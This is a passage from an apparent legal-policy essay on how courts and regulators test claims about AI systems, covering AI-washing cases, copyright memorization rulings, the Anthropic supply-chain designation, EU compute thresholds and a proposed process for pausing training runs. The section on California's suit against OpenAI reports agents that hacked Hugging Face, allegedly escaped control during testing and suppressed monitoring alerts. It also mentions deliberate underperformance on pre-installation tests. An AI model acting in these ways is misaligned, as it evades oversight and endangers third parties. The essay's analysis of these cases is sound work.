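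Demonstrations would have been much worse evidence, because an investor who tried the app and saw a purchase succeed could not tell whether the AI or a person had completed it. The SEC alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete purchases by hand, and that Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of possible investors whose later orders needed prompt attention.

Saniger's lawyers could argue that his answer was an estimate of how the software would perform in general, because it covered "the automation piece only" and assumed that Nate's users represented "the entire world". The word "today" in the investor's question makes that argument difficult. The most damaging message in the complaint, in which an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero", dates from June 2021, more than a year after his answer. Prosecutors will need earlier evidence of what he knew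 in February 2020, such as the engineers' regular updates to him.

Nate's former chief executive pleaded not guilty and was allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026 both cases were still at an early stage, with a conference in the criminal case set for November 5, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). The law firm calls it the first case of this kind to head toward trial instead of a settlement. In an earlier prosecution, Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty after advertising results for fraud-detection software that had analyzed "no actual data". A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

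### What "self-driving" means

Tesla sold driver-assistance software under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla said on its website that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do that when Tesla said this and still could not in December 2025, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

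The parties disagreed much more about Tesla's wording than about what its cars could do. Tesla had told the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in 2020 that its city driving feature needed a driver's constant attention, and its website carried a similar warning. The five-day hearing in July 2025 could therefore proceed without anyone testing a car. WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* reports that the DMV presented Tesla's website, emails, social media posts and complaints from users. The agency argued that an average consumer takes "self-driving" to mean full autonomy.

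The administrative law judge, who hears cases for state agencies, found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension, then asked a California court to overturn the decision. Tesla argues in its complaint, dated February 13, 2026, that the DMV never proved that consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

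Tesla's argument is a reasonable criticism of the complaints, since people who complain are not typical buyers. A survey asking several hundred buyers what they thought the car could do would be better evidence. But laws against misleading advertising often require only that a statement be likely to mislead, and it is hard to see "no action required" as anything else.

### Settling without a finding

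Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never made serious things up. The Texas attorney general called this "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, and settled with Pieces in September 2024. Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain what its measurements mean or have a third party substantiate them. The company denies breaking the law and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately.

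Either side could be right, because the settlement contains no finding. Checking the rate would also be very expensive. Clinicians would first have to agree on what counted as a "severe" error. A tester would then need about 300,000 summaries in a row without one to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. If a clinician took five minutes to check each summary, that would be 25,000 hours of work, or about 12 years for one person. Even if the claim was correct, there could have been up to 54 severe errors, because Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

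The SEC's first AI-washing cases, in March 2024, also ended in settlements. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Delphia had advertised that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well. The company had already told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data this way, so nobody had to investigate how well its predictions worked.

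### Whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether an AI model contains copies of the works used to train it. The High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, does not (*Getty Images v. Stability AI*), while a regional court in Munich found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o do (*GEMA v. OpenAI*).

Training only adjusts a model's weights, so no model keeps its training data as ordinary files. But sometimes the weights let the model reproduce a particular work almost exactly, which researchers call memorization.

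| | Getty v. Stability AI | GEMA v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine German songs |
| Agreed | The model does not store the photographs | OpenAI trained its models on the lyrics |
| Disputed | Whether a model can be an "infringing copy" because its makers copied works to train it | Whether the weights contain lyrics that the model can reproduce |
| Ruling | The model is not an infringing copy | The models contain copies |

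During the trial, Getty, the photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped a claim that the model's images reproduced Getty's photographs. Its remaining argument was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that a model that had never contained a copy was not an infringing copy, however its makers had trained it. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

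Unlike Getty, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had evidence that simple requests made ChatGPT produce much of the lyrics. OpenAI replied that its models store only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what they ask for. The judges thought the matches were too long and close to be coincidence, and concluded that the weights contained the lyrics in some form. European law covers copies "in any form", so it did not matter to the court that the lyrics were spread across many weights. OpenAI appealed.

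The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because both the legal questions and the facts differed. An English judge who followed Smith's reasoning could still find that GPT-4 was an infringing copy of a song it had memorized, and a German judge could clear an image model if nobody showed that it could reproduce the photographs in dispute.

One model can also contain some works and not others. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues chose 350,000 images that appeared especially often in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures for each, and recovered about 100 near-copies. A court should therefore ask whether a model contains a particular work, because the question of whether AI models contain copies is too general to have one answer.

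The Getty case also included a dispute over tests. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put distorted Getty or iStock watermarks on new images, which Getty said infringed its trademarks. Getty ran experiments to produce such images, and Stability objected that the prompts were contrived. The judge found some infringement by early versions, but the evidence was too weak to show any by later ones. She described her findings as "historic and extremely limited in scope".

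### One contested test in 11 cases

The table shows how the technical facts emerged in each case. "Contested test" means the two sides argued before a judge or another neutral decision-maker about a test of the system.

| Case | Source of the technical facts | Contested test? |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | The students' published tests | No, settled |
| DoNotPay | The company had no relevant test | No, settled |
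| Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto | Investigation by the SEC | No, settled |
| Pieces | None published | No, settled |
| Kubient | The chief executive's guilty plea | No |
| Nate | Internal records, if they prove what the government alleges | Not yet |
| Tesla (DMV) | Mostly agreed | No, the hearing was about words |
| Getty | Agreed on copies, experiments on watermarks | Yes, on watermarks |
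| GEMA | Lyrics that ChatGPT produced | No, the dispute was over what they proved |

Strictly, only Getty qualifies, and the test in that case was about watermarks. GEMA could also count, because the judges had to decide what the model's answers showed. Neither case involved measuring how well a model could do a job.

These cases are therefore weak precedents for a dispute over capability. A settlement binds only its parties, and a company may settle just because a trial would cost more. The Tesla decision applies one state's law, and a court may still overturn it. If a jury convicts Saniger, it will give no reasons. A judge deciding whether a benchmark score justified an advertisement will find plenty of guidance in these cases on what "accurate" or "automated" means, but almost none on how to run the test. The dispute over Newman's energy machine is a better guide to testing, although it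 did not involve AI.

Regulators have also mostly chosen easy cases. Nate's app allegedly had no working AI, Kubient had no data, and Workado had no relevant test. These cases are little help in judging a developer that slightly overstates how good its excellent model is, which is probably more common among frontier developers.

### Claims that escape a decision

Courts and regulators handle a claim well if it gives a number, refers to the present or past, and concerns something that somebody recorded. Workado's claim was especially easy to check because anyone who doubted the students' results could have downloaded the model for free and repeated their tests. If a developer claims that its model resolves 80% of customer requests without human help, the developer's logs can probably settle the matter, even if the model has since been replaced.

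A court is much less likely to decide whether a claim about general ability is true. If a developer says that its model "thinks like a scientist", a judge may dismiss the statement as puffery or, as with Musk's claim about GPT-4, decide the case on another ground. The FTC can still ask what evidence the developer had. But a frontier developer will usually have dozens of benchmark results, so the dispute will be about whether those results support the claim. DoNotPay avoided that dispute by settling.

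Claims about what a product will be able to do later are also hard to test. Tesla said from 2016 that its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Nobody could test this then because the software did not exist. Customers relied on the statement for eight years before Musk acknowledged in January 2025 that some owners who had bought the software would need a new computer.

The California customers suing Tesla over its self-driving claims may never get a ruling on whether those claims were false. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.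 The customers have asked the full court to reconsider. If they fail, each would have to sue separately over a few thousand dollars, which is less than one technical expert would cost.

Someone who paid $20 a month for an AI model that the developer replaced after three months has lost at most $60, which is too little to justify suing alone. Other subscribers may have seen different advertisements, which would make it harder to sue as a group. A company that paid $5 million has enough at stake to sue, but it may no longer be able to run the version it bought. Such a company should save dated copies of the seller's claims and test the model on its own work as soon as it gets access. Regulators could help smaller customers by requiring developers to keep each retired version, along with the tests used to support its advertising, until the time limit for lawsuits has passed.

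## Reviewing a government's finding about a model

In a contract or advertising case, someone has to decide what the evidence proves about the model. If a government agency has already made that finding and the developer challenges it, the judge instead asks whether the law allowed the agency to decide, whether it followed the right procedure, and whether its reasons fit its evidence. An agency can meet all three requirements and still be wrong about the model.

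US judges normally consider only the administrative record, meaning the material the agency had when it decided. A developer can't usually win by commissioning a better test afterward, so it needs to give the agency its evidence before the decision. Even if the developer wins, the judge may send the question back to the agency, which can reach the same result with better reasons.

### Technical predictions and legal words

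*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that nuclear waste would release no radiation once operators had buried it and sealed the site. Nobody could check this because no permanent site existed. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. The commission had acknowledged the uncertainty, and its overestimates of other releases partly offset any error. The Court held that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

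A court that defers to an agency can still reject its decision for bad reasoning. In the same month, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm*, the Court rejected an agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The agency thought carmakers would install belts that people could detach, but it had not considered requiring airbags instead.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) was about whether a statute let an agency make herring boats pay for government observers. Since 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a law means. Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits.

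Suppose a law let an agency restrict any model "capable of disabling a power grid", and the agency applied it to a model that had disabled a simulated grid. The table shows how a US court would probably divide the questions.

| Question | Whose answer usually prevails |
|---|---|
| Would the attack work on a real grid? | The agency's, if it gives good reasons |
| Did the simulation give the model unrealistic access? | The agency's, if its evidence supports the answer |
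| Does "capable" cover a model only after someone removes its safeguards? | The judge's |
| Is one success in 50 attempts enough? | The judge's, unless the law leaves the threshold to the agency |

An agency has less freedom here than Baltimore Gas suggests, because so many disputes about AI capabilities are really about what a word covers.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

In March 2026 the US defense department, now also called the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its national security systems. Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

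Anthropic had no means of doing this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplies a finished model and afterward can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the department's prompts. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before installing. The department did not dispute this evidence, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

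On August 27, Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on several grounds. The statute covered the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts and found no reason to expect Anthropic to commit one. The department had asked for the "most deferential" review, the standard from Baltimore Gas, but she said its finding had no basis even with maximum deference.

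Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute, which also covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate", listed alongside "sabotage", meant something deliberately deceptive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary.

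The judges disagreed about whether a law about a product's risks also covers the developer's honest changes to the next version. After Loper Bright, judges decide that question without deferring to the department. Neither ruling depended on Anthropic being able to access a deployed model.

The department's worry about future versions was more reasonable than its original claim. AISI's exercise on underperforming models suggests that tests before installation might well miss a deliberate flaw. But the department put no such evidence in its record and did not explain why its own tests would fail. The worry also applies to every developer. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department also conceded in California that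 Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The EU's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act also sets out a procedure for deciding which models qualify.

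1. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.
2. The developer can argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model stays in the category.
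3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It considers benchmark results, autonomy, tools, number of users and similar evidence.
4. After six months, the developer of a model designated this way can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for new reasons.

Under the presumption, the Commission does not have to prove what each large model can do. The developer has the burden of proof, which is fair because it has the model and the test results.

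Training compute is a disputed measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute are typically too high. These models could still exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶, so some of the world's best models may fall outside it.

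A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027, when the EU's presumption would no longer apply to it even though it was just as capable. If the Commission notices such a model, it can change the threshold or designate the model individually.

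A developer has two months to challenge a designation in the EU's General Court, and the designation normally stays in force during the case. On complex technical questions, EU judges mostly look for obvious errors, but they also check that the evidence is accurate and complete enough to support the conclusion.

A case about a microscope shows how demanding that check can be. The Technical University of Munich had imported a Japanese electron microscope, which was free of duty if no European manufacturer made an equivalent. The European Commission's experts decided that a Philips model was equivalent. In 1991 the Court of Justice declared the decision invalid, without ruling on whether the two microscopes were equivalent. It found that nothing showed the experts knew enough about the fields in which the university would use the microscope, that the university had had no chance to put its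 case to them, and that the Commission had given inadequate reasons.

The closest precedent for the presumption is less encouraging for developers. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a "gatekeeper" under a competition law that presumes market power from a company's size and number of users. ByteDance tried to rebut the presumption and failed, and the General Court dismissed its challenge in July 2024. Even on a fast track, the ruling came ten months after the designation, and an AI developer could release three models in that time.

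The AI Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. No EU court appears to have ruled on a systemic-risk designation yet.

### California v. OpenAI

A government that goes to court as an ordinary claimant gets no deference and has to prove its account of the model. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face that METR later investigated. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight.

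*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes two legal claims. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. This claim generally doesn't depend on what the company knew. The second claim is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court required proof that companies promoting lead paint for homes actually knew of the danger. OpenAI will probably ask for the same standard. The state could reply that OpenAI ran the dangerous activity itself, so the state should only have to prove that the company ought to have foreseen the harm.

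On either standard, the state should consider separately whether OpenAI knew that its agents could break into a company, that they might try without instructions, and that the test environment might not hold them. OpenAI can hardly claim ignorance of the first, since it was testing the agents' hacking skills. Its knowledge of the other two will be harder to prove. Smalley reports an allegation that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and another that it ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

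Only an escape before July would help show what OpenAI should have expected that month, so the dates of those incidents matter. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. That report is weak evidence of what the company knew three months earlier, though it may help justify an order about future tests.

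OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The second point may be a good argument against punishing only OpenAI, but it is risky on foreseeability, because if every laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could have foreseen it too.

The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information". Now that it has sued, it can ask a judge to order the company to produce dated incident reports and messages. The state wants changes to OpenAI's practices, repayment and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. For 80 incidents, the penalties would total at most $200,000, so the court-ordered changes matter much more unless the judge counts each misled customer as a separate violation.

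### Secret evidence

A government may want to keep its evidence about a model secret because it describes a working cyberattack or would expose a spy. US judges can read classified evidence without showing it to the developer or its lawyers. But the government must generally give a US company the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site. In an emergency, the government may act first and hear the response afterward, for example if a suspected terrorist group could move its money.

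The Anthropic case suggests that a developer loses the chance to rebut the government's claims when the evidence is secret. Anthropic saw the reasons for the designation only after it had sued, but the department filed its whole record publicly. Anthropic could then answer the memo's claim that it could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation by explaining why it had no way to do so. If the memo had been classified, Lin would have heard only the government's lawyers explain that claim, and she might well have believed it.

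The two courts also disagreed about whether the delay mattered. Lin held that a hearing beforehand could have cleared up the department's "core misunderstanding" of the technology. The D.C. Circuit thought any error was harmless because the department later considered Anthropic's reply and rejected it. Lin's view is more convincing for technical mistakes, since officials are less likely to admit them after announcing a decision.

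British courts can appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. The advocate usually can't discuss the evidence with that party after reading it. A security-cleared engineer would be more useful to an AI developer, because an advocate could question a witness's honesty but might not know that a deployed model can't be updated remotely.

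The government could also disclose much more about a secret test without helping an attacker, including the model version, the tools, the safeguards, and the number of attempts and successes. With that information, the developer could spot a problem like the setup error in the Zero Energy test.

### Blocking a training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed giving the US government the power to block risky training. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and he opposes a general pause. An agency deciding whether to block training would have to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, and *Baltimore Gas* suggests that judges would defer heavily to its prediction.

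The law would first have to say whether the developer must prove safety or the agency must prove danger. US drug makers have to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Under a 1976 law on chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk. It spent ten years assembling a case against asbestos, and in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of its ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. An AI agency with that burden would rarely stop a training run in time. But a developer can't prove that an unfinished model will be safe. A reasonable compromise would require the agency to produce specific evidence of danger, which the developer would then have to answer.

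The best evidence would be test results from the previous model and from partly trained versions of the new one, along with the developer's forecasts and its record of containing agents. The agency could use the amount of computing to choose which runs to examine, but the amount would be a poor reason to block one.

There is a good case for acting before the proof is complete. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in gasoline despite disputed evidence of harm, because the law allowed the EPA to act against a danger before anyone had proved actual harm. To take invented figures, suppose blocking a run for 60 days costs $1 billion, the run has a 5% chance of leading to $100 billion of harm, and a review would prevent half of that harm. The block would prevent $2.5 billion of harm on average, so it would be worth the cost even though the harm is very unlikely.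 It would break even if the chance of harm were 2%.

An agency could justify almost any order this way by assuming a large enough disaster. The law should therefore require the agency to publish its estimates and to provide stronger evidence the longer a block lasts, with terms like these.

1. The agency may pause a run for 14 days if it has specific evidence of a serious danger. It must name the danger and hand over its unclassified evidence immediately. The developer saves the partly trained model so that it can resume later.
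2. The developer answers within seven days, while an outside tester examines the saved model. A security-cleared engineer chosen by the developer sees any secret evidence.
3. By day 14, an official who had no part in the pause holds a hearing. The pause can continue to day 60 only if the danger is a realistic possibility and the developer's precautions don't deal with it.
4. After day 60, the agency must show that the danger is more likely than not, or that the developer has refused a precaution that would control it.
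5. A court rules on any challenge within 30 days.

Courts can work this fast, but only if someone requires them to. Lin temporarily blocked the Anthropic designation after about three weeks, while the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel one. Their full rulings took nearly six and seven months. By then, a blocked developer could have lost its lead to a foreign rival.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. He means that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The objection is serious for the testing requirements, since Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can. It is weaker for the power to block training, which would fall mainly on the biggest developers, including Anthropic. But an agency that depended on those developers for its experts might judge rivals' training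 runs more dangerous than the developers' own. If the agency published its reasons, the rivals could compare how it had treated similar runs and cite any unexplained difference in court.
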